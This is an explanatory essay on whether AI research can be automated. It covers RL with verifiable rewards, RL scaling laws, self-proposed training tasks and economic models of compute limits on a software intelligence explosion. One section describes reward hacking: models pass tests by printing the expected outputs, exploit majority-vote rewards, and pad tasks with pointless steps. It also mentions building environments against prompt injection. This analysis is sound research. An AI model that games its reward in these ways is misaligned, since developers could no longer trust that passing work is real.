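A Go program can win with moves no human would choose, but a driving program has to share the road with human drivers. If it practises only with copies of itself, it may learn conventions that work among the copies but confuse human drivers. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues measured how much human data it takes to prevent this in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026).

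They rewarded simulated cars for reaching a destination and penalised them for colliding or leaving the road. They also trained a separate model to imitate human drivers, and added a penalty when the self-play program's choices differed from that model's:

total loss = RL loss + λ × D_KL(imitation model ‖ self-play program)

D_KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Cornelisse and colleagues then tested the programs among recorded human drivers and counted the collisions the programs caused.

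| Training method | Human driving data | Runs with an at-fault collision |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% |
| Self-play with imitation penalty | 10 minutes | 1.4% |
| Self-play with imitation penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% |
| Self-play with imitation penalty | 30 hours | 0.8% |
| Imitation alone | 30 minutes | 12.5% |
| Imitation alone | 52 days | 1.6% |

The self-play programs practised for the equivalent of about 63 years, which took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. Half an hour of human driving provided most of the benefit. However, the simulations also took their road layouts, starting positions and destinations from a large collection of real drives, so the total human input was more than 30 minutes. The recorded drivers could not react to the program's car. The programs trained with 30 minutes of human data also left the road more often than those trained with none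 (1.4% against 0.6%).

The study suggests that when generated data can teach most of a skill, a small amount of human data may be enough to teach the conventions people expect. An automated researcher might similarly need some human examples to learn to present its work in a way people can follow. The study does not show that the programs drive better than people.

### How AI research differs from these cases

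AlphaGo Zero, AlphaProof and the driving programs could all easily make millions of attempts, and each had a reliable way to score them. Reddy and Karmakar argue that the shortage is of trustworthy rewards rather than training data, because a model can generate unlimited data if something can check it.

AI researchers can run large numbers of experiments only at a small scale. With 10^26 FLOP, a laboratory could run ten million experiments of 10^19 FLOP each, but only ten of 10^25. Small experiments do not always predict the results of large ones. The Transformer's advantage over older networks grew with compute, and some ways of filtering data helped small models but not larger ones. An automated researcher that learned only from small experiments could become very good at finding methods that work in those experiments but fail at full size.

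Scoring the attempts is also harder. A program can measure a trained model's loss exactly, but loss does not show whether the experiment addressed an important question. It may take years to find out whether a research direction was the right choice, whereas a game of Go has a result after a few hundred moves. In self-play, the opponent also improves at the same rate as the learner, which keeps the task usefully difficult. Models could set research problems for one another, but a laboratory would still need a way to judge which problems were worth solving.

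These difficulties affect some parts of AI research more than others. If the task is to make training code run faster without changing its output, a computer can try many versions and measure each one. AI systems could become superhuman at such work by training on their own attempts, well before they have better judgement than people about what to investigate.

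## Reinforcement learning as a way to turn compute into training data

A language model can learn from its own attempts if there is a way to check them, much as AlphaGo Zero learned from its own games. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. How much a model can improve this way depends on how much it learns from each attempt and on who supplies the tasks.

### One round of training

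Take a mathematics problem with a known answer. The model writes 16 attempts, each a long chain of reasoning that ends in an answer. The verifier compares each answer with the known one and gives a reward r of 1 or 0. In GRPO, a widely used method, the training program then scores each attempt against the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If four of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success has an advantage of about 1.73, and each failure about −0.58. The program makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely, in proportion to these advantages. The updated model then attempts more problems.

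If all 16 attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. With a success rate of p and G attempts, the probability of this is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

If a model has probability p of solving a task on each of G independent attempts, the probability that every attempt fails is almost zero when p is 50% and G is 16, but about 85% when p is 1%. Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explorer-Zero* that keeping this probability low on harder tasks requires the number of attempts to grow in proportion to 1/p.

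In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain that training a model to imitate examples requires a question, a worked solution and an answer, while RL requires only the question and answer because the model produces the working itself. Compute therefore replaces the expert who would have written the solution, but someone still has to provide the problem and a way to check the model's answer.

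### What a model learns from one pass or fail

Information theory uses bits to measure how much a learner finds out. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. When a model sees the next token of a text, it receives log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability it had assigned to that token. If there are 100,000 possible tokens and the model gives each the same probability, it receives about 17 bits. A trained model with a loss of 2 nats per token receives about 2.9 bits per token on average.

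A pass-or-fail result provides, on average,

H(p) = p × log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1/(1 − p))

bits, where p is now the success rate. This is 1 bit when p is 50% and only about 0.08 when p is 1%. The model receives it once per attempt, however long the attempt was.

| What the model learns from | Bits per token | Compared with text |
|---|---|---|
| Text, at a loss of 2 | 2.9 | – |
| 1,000-token attempt, 50% success rate | 0.001 | 2,900 times less |
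| 100,000-token attempt, 50% success rate | 0.00001 | 290,000 times less |
| 100,000-token attempt, 1% success rate | 0.0000008 | 3.6 million times less |

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that RL provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pre-training. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) explains that models also write more slowly than they read. A model can process a whole document at once but has to write one token at a time, and the chips spend much of the writing time moving data in and out of memory.

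Longer tasks also tend to have lower success rates. Suppose a model gets each step right 90% of the time and one wrong step ruins the attempt. It completes a ten-step task in about 35% of attempts, so each success takes about 2.9 attempts, or 29 steps. It completes a 50-step task in about 0.5% of attempts, so each success takes about 194 attempts, or 9,700 steps. A task five times as long therefore takes over 300 times as much compute per success.

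Even so, RL works much better than a count of bits would suggest. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used only 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pre-training. RL probably works this well because some bits are far more useful than others. Many of the bits in a web page record which of several good words the writer chose, while a verifier's bit records whether the model did the task. A pre-trained model may also be able to approach a problem in several ways, and learning which one works takes little information.

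A fixed penalty would increase the compute RL needs, but RL could still improve the model. However, the penalty grows with the length of the task, which is a greater concern for automated research.

### Scaling laws for RL

Khatri and colleagues wanted to predict the result of a large RL run from its early stages. They fitted this curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute used for RL, and R(C) is the average success rate on problems held out of training. R₀ is the starting success rate, and A is the ceiling that R(C) approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the gain from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. When B is 2, a run with three times C_mid achieves 90% of the gain, and one with ten times C_mid achieves 99%.

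The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). Most experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 53,000 mathematics problems. The largest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to its first half closely predicted the second half.

| Change to the training method | Effect |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic when calculating token probabilities | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
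| A different formula for updating the model | Much higher ceiling |
| Longer attempts (up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | Slower at first, higher ceiling |
| More problems in each update | Slower at first, higher ceiling |
| A larger model | Much higher ceiling |
| Less idle time for the chips | Much faster, similar ceiling |
| A different way of rescaling rewards | Little difference |

These effects overlapped. When Khatri and colleagues reversed one choice at a time in their final method, most versions reached about the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed. For example, the more precise arithmetic made little difference for the 8-billion-parameter model once the other improvements were in place.

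The curve describes a fixed model practising on a fixed set of problems. Under those conditions, extra compute eventually stops helping, and further progress requires a better model, a better method or new problems. However, a ceiling on one set of problems doesn't establish a limit on ability, because no success rate can exceed 100% and a harder set would have its own curve.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared this curve with a simpler law, in which each doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score:

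R(C) = R₀ + b × log(C/C_ref)

Here b is the rate of improvement and C_ref is a reference amount of compute. They fitted both laws to the first 200 steps of training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Both laws fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly, because the middle of Khatri's curve is nearly straight when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Between 27% and 73% of the total gain, the curve differs from a straight line by at most about 2% of that total.

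The laws' predictions differ only for later in a run. A model trained on mathematics alone followed the straight line more closely, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off as Khatri's curve predicts. A developer who has seen only the early part of a run therefore can't tell how close the ceiling is. Predictions were also less reliable for coding and planning tests than for mathematics.

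Predictability also depends on the measure. In Zheng and colleagues' video-game experiments, Elo ratings were predictable but average game scores were not. Elo ratings have no maximum, so they can keep rising, whereas a success rate must flatten as it nears 100%.

In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) examined how often a developer can reuse the same problems. They trained Qwen models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems. When they held the total amount of training constant, using each problem 25 times did no significant harm, but using each one 100 times caused overfitting. Pre-training text starts to lose value after far fewer repeats. Problems can probably be reused more because the model writes new attempts each time. Developers can therefore use a lot of compute on a limited supply of human-written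 problems.

It is less clear whether RL compute can keep growing as it has. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses results from OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that matching the benefit of letting a model think 100 times longer takes 10,000 times more RL compute. Developers could afford large increases at first because they started with so little RL. If RL begins at 3.75% of pre-training compute, a tenfold increase raises the combined total by about a third, but the next tenfold increase multiplies it by about 3.5. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data behind Ord's estimate is thin and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly.

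### Whether RL adds abilities or sharpens existing ones

If RL only makes a model more consistent at what it could already do occasionally, RL may not take the model far beyond human level. Researchers test for this by giving the model many attempts at each problem and counting the problems it solves at least once.

Suppose a base model (the model before RL) solves one problem in 20% of attempts and another in 1%. RL raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 10.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves the first and has a 92% chance of solving the second, for an average of 96%. The RL model can't exceed 50% because it never solves the second problem.

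Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared RL models with their base models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL models did better with a few attempts at each problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL version when each had 128 attempts.

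Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to 25 very hard problems from a school mathematics test, and found at least one attempt with sound reasoning for 24 of them. They concluded that the RL methods of the time made existing reasoning more likely but did not create new reasoning. Distillation from a stronger model did extend what a model could solve.

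One reply is that the RL runs were too short. In 2025, the ProRL project trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours on a mix of reasoning tasks. According to a summary by Khatri and colleagues, the model found solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities and rivalled larger models on some tests.

Later evidence suggests that both sides are right about some tasks. Cheng, Huang and colleagues gave models 1,024 attempts at each problem and found that RL usually reduced the number of mathematics problems they could solve. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, RL on mathematics raised the share of problems solved from 34% to 51%. Adding programming problems to the training reversed the effect on a programming test. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split between easy and hard problems, based on about 120,000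 GPU-hours of experiments. More attempts per problem during training mainly made models more consistent on easy problems, but helped them find rare successes on hard ones and so solve more of them.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues also compared the methods the Qwen model used before and after RL. In 12.7% of its answers, the RL model used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. In one programming task, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the RL answers used a faster search. These differences are weak evidence of new abilities, because a method that the base model uses 1% of the time has an 85% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. In their mathematical model, RL can increase or reduce the number of problems solved just by changing how often an AI uses methods it already has.

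Sharpening can still make new problems solvable in practice. Suppose a hard problem requires three steps, and the base model gets each one right 1% of the time. It would solve the whole problem once in a million attempts. If practice on easier problems raises each step to 50%, the model solves the hard problem in one attempt out of eight. The base model could already produce every step, but finding the full solution by sampling from it was impractical. The new solutions can then serve as training data for harder problems. This fails if some necessary step has almost no chance of occurring, or if RL suppresses a method needed for later problems.

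Evidence on whether skills transfer to other fields is also mixed. Tan and colleagues found that practice on mathematics barely helped with programming or science questions and made larger models worse at logic puzzles. When Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Google Gemma model on the same mathematics problems, one model often improved on other tasks where the other got worse. Research judgement is hard to check, so laboratories would like to improve it through practice on checkable tasks, but these results give them little reason to count on that.

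### Models that write their own tasks

Problems written by people may eventually be too easy for a superhuman system to learn from. Zhao and colleagues therefore had one model both propose and solve tasks. In the simplest kind of task, the model writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. The model then tries to predict that output without running the program. In other tasks, it tries to find an input that produces a given output, or to reconstruct a program from examples.

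Absolute Zero trains a model on tasks the model proposes itself. The reward for proposing a task is 1 − s, where s is the model's average success rate on it, but zero if the model always succeeds or always fails. This favours tasks that are hard but possible. The trained model scored an average of 1.8 points higher on programming and mathematics than earlier models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected examples, though its base model had already learned from human text in pre-training.

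R-Zero, another 2025 system, works without a program to check the answers. One model sets mathematics problems and another solves them, and training treats the solver's most common answer as correct. Kwan and colleagues, whose OpenSIR system also relies on majority votes, tested R-Zero and Absolute Zero on models that had already been trained extensively after pre-training. Neither method raised average mathematics scores by more than 1.6 points, and both made the strongest model, Qwen3-8B, worse.

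R-Zero's problems covered only a few topics. OpenSIR avoids this by rewarding problems that differ from earlier ones. Without that reward, its problems covered 3,328 mathematical concepts instead of 5,914, and the model's average score was 2.7 points lower. Even with the reward, progress eventually levelled off.

OpenSIR also shows why it is hard to generate problems at the limit of a model's ability. In its standard version, the solver's most common answer to a problem had to appear in at least half of its attempts. GPT-5, a much stronger model, agreed with that answer for 71% of a sample of problems. When Kwan and colleagues lowered the threshold to a tenth of attempts, the problems became harder, but agreement fell to 42% and nearly all the benefit of training disappeared. Many of the problems that looked hard were flawed. A system beyond human level would have no stronger model to identify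 the flawed ones.

Explorer-Zero avoids some of these errors by having the proposer carry out each task before setting it. The proposer explores a simulated environment, such as a set of phone apps, and changes something in it. The program saves the resulting state, which the solver must then reach from the same starting point. The program also saves intermediate states so that the solver can earn partial credit for an unfinished task, which provides more information than a single pass or fail. By the end of training, about 22% of attempts earned no reward, compared with 39% without partial credit.

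| Training | ALFWorld (household tasks) | ScienceWorld (science experiments) | AppWorld (apps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.1% | 7.0% | 25.2% |
| Tasks the system wrote | 85.1% | 42.9% | 59.7% |
| Tasks people wrote | 95.7% | 49.6% | 62.7% |
| The system's tasks, then people's | 98.6% | 63.3% | 69.2% |

The model had 4 billion parameters in the first two environments and 30 billion in AppWorld. Human tasks gave better results in all three, but the system's own tasks provided most of the benefit. Combining the two worked best, though it also involved more training.

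Some systems described as free of human data still depend on it. In *CPMöbius*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a "coach" model when its problems improved a "player" model. They chose this cooperative design because a model rewarded for setting problems that another model fails can end up setting nonsensical ones. The player's average mathematics score rose by 4.9 points, but they first trained the coach on 4,000 existing examples, and they measured the player's improvement on a fixed set of test problems.

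### Rewards that a model can exploit

RL strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward, whether or not the developer intended it. If the reward depends on software tests, a program can pass by recognising the test inputs and printing the expected outputs. Researchers call this reward hacking.

The risk of rewarding cheating is greater on hard tasks. Suppose a model finds a real solution in 0.1% of attempts and a way to fool the verifier in 1%. Ten out of every eleven rewards then go to cheating, and training makes cheating more common. Extra compute doesn't help, because it produces more of both, so the developer has to improve the verifier.

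A verifier that checks only the final answer can reward bad reasoning, even in an honest attempt. Yue and colleagues examined the six competition problems that an RL model answered correctly in fewer than 5% of attempts, and for two of them they found no correct answer backed by sound reasoning. Using majority voting as the reward is easier to exploit, because a model can earn full reward by giving the same wrong answer every time.

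A model that writes tasks can also exploit its reward. Explorer-Zero's proposer gets more reward for tasks with more intermediate steps, so it could have added pointless ones. Liu and colleagues gave no credit for duplicates, and a larger share of the proposer's actions contributed to the final task than in a version without the extra reward. But they note that their verifier checks only whether the solver finished the task, not whether the task was safe or appropriate. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues rewarded Absolute Zero only for the format and correctness of its answers, and a version based on Llama 3.1 occasionally wrote alarming things in its reasoning.

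### The experts who build RL environments

A good environment needs realistic tasks, a starting situation in which each task is possible, and a verifier that is hard to fool. Producing the data for AppWorld took five months of human work. Explorer-Zero later trained without the human-written tasks, but still in the simulated apps that people had built.

Some environments can only be built with the help of scarce experts. Trajectory Labs, which builds RL environments for several leading AI companies, has a project that trains models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. Designing the tasks takes people skilled at attacking AI systems, and the company's chief executive, Peter McIntyre, told Transformer that there are few of them to hire. He also warned that companies that try to build environments too quickly will "just produce slop".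 He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the results from OpenSIR also suggest that large numbers of poor tasks are of little use.

For AI research, the experts already work at the laboratories, and a computer can check much of the code, so running the attempts could cost more than the experts and the checking. If each attempt at a research task includes an experiment of 10^19 FLOP, a group of 16 takes 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP, which is more than it takes to pre-train a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens. If the reward is only a pass or a fail, the model receives at most 16 bits of information from the group. Rewards based on measurements taken during the experiments could provide more, but people or AI systems would first have to work out which measurements indicate good research.

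## Economic models of compute as a limit on automated AI research

When AI systems do the research, a laboratory can add researchers by running more copies of a model, but the copies still need chips to test their ideas. Economists model a similar problem, in which a factory doubles its staff but not its machines. Several groups have adapted economists' models to AI research to judge whether a software intelligence explosion is possible. In such an explosion, progress would keep accelerating because AI improves AI software, while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed.

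### Returns to research effort

Eth and Davidson (2025) argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that fully automated research would accelerate if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. Each time the total research effort since a field began doubles, the compute efficiency of the field's software rises by a factor of 2^r.

To see why, suppose that AI does all the research and that doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Once cumulative effort has doubled, there are 2^r times as many researchers. Doubling it again takes twice as much work as the last doubling did, so the time needed changes by a factor of

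2 / 2^r = 2^(1 − r)

Progress speeds up only if r is above 1. With r = 2, each doubling of efficiency takes half as long as the one before. With r = 1, every doubling takes the same time, and with r = 0.5, each takes 41% longer than the one before.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three fields of AI research. Chan and colleagues give their central estimates as 1.2 to 1.9, but only one of the three 90% intervals lies wholly above 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.71. Chan and colleagues put the average of these estimates into a model in which efficiency, A, grows at a rate proportional to

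A^(λ − β)

Here λ measures how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work at once, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and r is λ/β. With λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling of efficiency takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the pace of progress rises tenfold in about a year and a half.

A λ of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. This is hard to believe, since larger teams usually duplicate some work. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) assumes a λ of 0.6. With that value and the same r, progress would take about three years to become ten times as fast, and efficiency would first have to improve about a million-fold instead of a few hundred-fold. Both calculations ignore any shortage of compute for experiments.

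### How scarce compute could cap the pace

To include compute, economists use a formula that combines two inputs:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is research compute and L is cognitive labour, with today's value of each set to 1. The weight a is roughly the share of research spending that goes to compute. The constant ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. Many economists instead use the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). The inputs are complements if σ is below 1, meaning that a shortage of one makes the other less useful, and substitutes if σ is above 1.

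When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, which leaves a maximum pace of

Y_max = a^(1/ρ) × K

With a = 0.5, K = 1 and ρ = −0.2, the maximum is 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's pace, however many AI researchers there are and however clever they are.

When ρ = −1, the formula becomes 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L), which describes a project that spends half its time on thinking and half on waiting for experiments. Unlimited labour removes the thinking time, so the project finishes twice as fast.

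| ρ | σ | Speed-up with 900 times the labour | Speed-up with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30× | No limit |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 17× | 1,024× |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10× | 32× |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.8× | 5.7× |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.7× | 4× |
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0× | 2× |

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) reports that estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI had used an estimate of about −0.4, for American manufacturing, to argue that a software intelligence explosion would end before efficiency improved tenfold.

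Davidson keeps a at 0.5 and treats it as less important than ρ, but a has a large effect on the maximum. With ρ = −0.2, raising a to 0.75 lowers the maximum from 32× to about 4×, and lowering a to 0.25 raises the maximum to 1,024×.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out what an explosion would require in each case. If compute and labour are substitutes, r only has to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1/(1 − a). When a is 0.5, that threshold is 2, which is higher than any of the three central estimates of r. If compute and labour are complements, an explosion requires new ideas to become easier to find as the field advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

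### What four AI companies bought

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ directly, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Their method relies on how companies respond to prices:

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the average wage and p is the price of compute. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, so w/p rises tenfold. If a company then uses ten times as much compute per employee (K/H), it spends the same share of its budget on compute as before, and σ = 1. If K/H rises more than tenfold, the company is replacing labour with compute, and σ is above 1.

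On this measure, σ was 2.58, so compute and labour looked like strong substitutes. When the relative price of compute fell tenfold, compute per employee rose about 380-fold.

Whitfill and Wu then considered the possibility that research needs experiments close in size to the largest training runs. The number of these that a company can afford is

E = x × (research compute / training compute)

The factor x accounts for learning from experiments smaller than a full training run. If an experiment a thousandth the size is informative enough, x is 1,000. Training runs grew faster than compute became cheaper, so the price of each experiment rose faster than wages. The companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to experiments, which suggests that researchers could not replace experiments. This version gave σ = −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically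 indistinguishable from zero. At σ = 0, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The two answers differ because of what counts as an experiment. If experiments of a fixed size are enough, better software lets a laboratory run more of them on the same chips. Efficiency then multiplies both inputs, and doubling both doubles the research effort:

F(A × K, A × L) = A × F(K, L)

F is the research effort that compute and labour produce together. There is then no cap, even if the two are complements. But if only experiments near the size of the largest runs are useful, better software makes the experiments and the training runs more efficient by the same factor, so A cancels out of the ratio. The number of useful experiments then stays fixed unless AI researchers find ways to increase x. Whether they can keep increasing x may therefore matter more than the exact value of ρ.

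The data are too weak to distinguish between the two versions. According to the news outlet The Information, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to all four companies in every year. The number of near-frontier experiments, one of the inputs whose effect they want to measure, therefore never changes in their data. Training compute also appears on both sides of the second equation, which helps explain why that equation accounts for 98% of the variation.

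The true ratio of experiment compute to training compute may be very different. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI also use much more compute for experiments than for final runs. An error in the ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but it may well have changed.

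Whitfill and Wu's staff numbers include people who do no research, and they filled in many wages from job advertisements and salary websites. Using only data from DeepMind, which had the best wage data, gave similar results of 2.30 and −0.01. But when they calculated the price of compute differently, the first estimate fell to 0.89, which would make compute and labour weak complements. They describe this as qualitatively similar, even though it is on the other side of the threshold for whether an explosion is plausible.

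### Whether AI researchers could manage with less compute

Davidson thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0 for AI research, higher than most estimates for other industries. Those estimates typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while automated research could increase it by many factors of ten. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to zero, possibly because companies find new ways of working that make better use of the plentiful input. Reorganising can take a factory years, but Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers might do it in days or weeks. However, they might need compute for experiments to find out which new ways of working are better.

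A thought experiment also casts doubt on a low cap. With ρ = −1, having ten times as many researchers would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.8, while having a tenth as many would slow it by a factor of 5.5. It would be a strange coincidence if extra researchers became nearly useless right at the number companies now employ. A sceptic could answer that this is to be expected, because companies try to hire as many researchers as their compute can keep busy.

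The estimates from other industries also count workers without accounting for their ability or speed. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Their median answer was six times. If AI systems become much better than the best human researchers, their judgement might save more compute than extra copies of an average researcher could.

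Researchers could save compute by testing ideas in smaller models, choosing experiments more carefully and stopping unpromising ones early. Because of these savings, Davidson considers a maximum speed-up below 10× implausible and one below 30× somewhat implausible, so he sets his lower bound at −0.2. This bound depends on judgement and on keeping a at 0.5, and he acknowledges that a sceptic could simply accept a low maximum.

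But small experiments can mislead. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. Davidson replies that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips for ten years, so researchers have been able to run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. If these experiments were essential, he argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it did not.

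But training compute was growing rapidly in those years, and the Transformer helps more in larger runs, which could have hidden a slowdown in new methods. With training compute fixed, that benefit would stop growing, so estimates of r from the period are probably too high, though by an uncertain amount. Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation implies that holding compute at 10^18 FLOP removes about half of the doublings in efficiency. If the same proportion applied to r, it would roughly halve.

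A correction in the other direction could be just as large. Ho's newer estimate of software progress, 10× a year instead of 3×, would about double r, which is roughly the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Ho nevertheless concludes in his essay for Epoch AI that an explosion is less likely than he had thought. AI researchers might discover methods that greatly improve models without more training compute, but he suspects such methods are hard to find, because otherwise people would have found them already.

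Davidson also argues that AI can improve in several ways, and that it is enough for one of them to avoid the compute limit. For example, researchers could build better software tools around an existing model, which takes few large experiments. But Forethought's forecasting paper warns that such improvements may soon run out if the underlying model stays the same.

### What AI researchers expect

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that their company had replaced each employee with 30 AI copies, equally skilled but thinking 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much cognitive labour. Compute for experiments would keep growing at its usual rate, and the company would have extra compute to run the copies.

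Most of the researchers said the main limit on progress was the time needed to run experiments. One said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for compute, so more thinking would not help enormously. The interview summary gives a range of 2 to 20 times for the overall speed-up, though one answer was slightly lower.

| Researcher | Overall speed-up of AI progress | Time saved by using smaller experiments |
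|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5× to 3× | 5% speed-up |
| 2 | 3.3× | More than the 1.5× to 2× from having no bugs |
| 3 | 20× | 10× |
| 4 | 10× at first, about 3× over a longer period | "Massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | 3× at first, 5× to 10× over a longer period | 15% to 20% speed-up |

Much of the disagreement is about whether small experiments can replace large ones, which is also where Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ. One researcher gave the example of training a model on human ratings of its answers, which works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve GPT-2. A laboratory that tested the idea only on a small model might have abandoned it.

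Forethought calculates that the answers average about 5×. It doubles this to 10× for software alone, assuming that software has recently contributed half of all progress. The formula gives the same tenfold speed-up for 900 times the labour if ρ is −0.2, the low end of Davidson's range. But the same conversion would raise the highest answer to 40×, more than the 30× that the formula gives even when ρ is zero.

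A separate group of AI researchers, interviewed for the *AI 2027* forecast, thought that ten times less compute would slow their work by about 40%. If that is right, researchers can adapt to a shortage fairly well, but they may not be able to adapt to having a thousand times less.

Five interviews are too few for a reliable average, especially since Forethought found the researchers through its own contacts and thinks they expect faster progress than the field as a whole. The interviews also took place in March 2024, before companies released reasoning models or AI agents that could carry out research tasks.

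### Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion

Forethought's forecasting paper starts with an r of 1.4 from research on image recognition and adjusts it for the conditions of a software intelligence explosion.

| Adjustment | r after the adjustment |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1.4 |
| Efficient training produces more capable researchers as well as more of them | 2.8 |
| Improvements after pre-training | 4 |
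| Compute for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer exploit larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns decline as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Only some of these adjustments are based on data. For the fifth row, Forethought compared two measures of progress in image recognition. Efficiency doubled every nine months when the measure included gains from larger models, but only every 16 months at a fixed level of ability. Forethought's range for r, from 0.4 to 3.6, therefore includes values that imply rapid acceleration and values that imply rapid slowing.

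The simulations begin when AI can replace a company's researchers on the same terms as in the interviews. Software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. It then speeds up or slows down depending on r, until software approaches a limit between a million and 10^16 times its starting efficiency. In about 60% of the simulations, at least three years' worth of AI progress happens in one year, and in about 20%, at least ten years' worth does.

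These simulations set ρ to zero, so fixed experiment compute lowers r but does not cap the pace of progress. Davidson thinks zero is probably a little too high. He argues that values between −0.2 and 0 give similar results early in an explosion, but with 900 times the labour the formula already gives 10× at −0.2 and 30× at 0.

A newer model, from Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), separates capability from efficiency. It assumes that more capable AI can do a larger share of research tasks, while more efficient AI does more work per chip on the tasks it can already do. In the model, an intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough, because running more copies of an AI doesn't help with tasks it can't do. GovAI, which published the work, reports that an explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations, and that the rate of efficiency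 improvement accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about whether one would occur.

| Source | Outcome | Probability | Treatment of compute limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, simulations | At least 3 years of progress in one year | About 60% | Lower r, no cap on pace |
| Forethought, simulations | At least 10 years of progress in one year | About 20% | Lower r, no cap on pace |
| Forethought, Davidson's judgement | Effective compute rises at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more chips | 10% to 40% | Included |
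| Epoch AI, Ho's judgement | Software efficiency rises 100,000-fold in one year | About 15% | Included |
| GovAI, simulations | Self-sustaining acceleration with fixed compute and human labour | 49% | Excludes limits on experiments and training |

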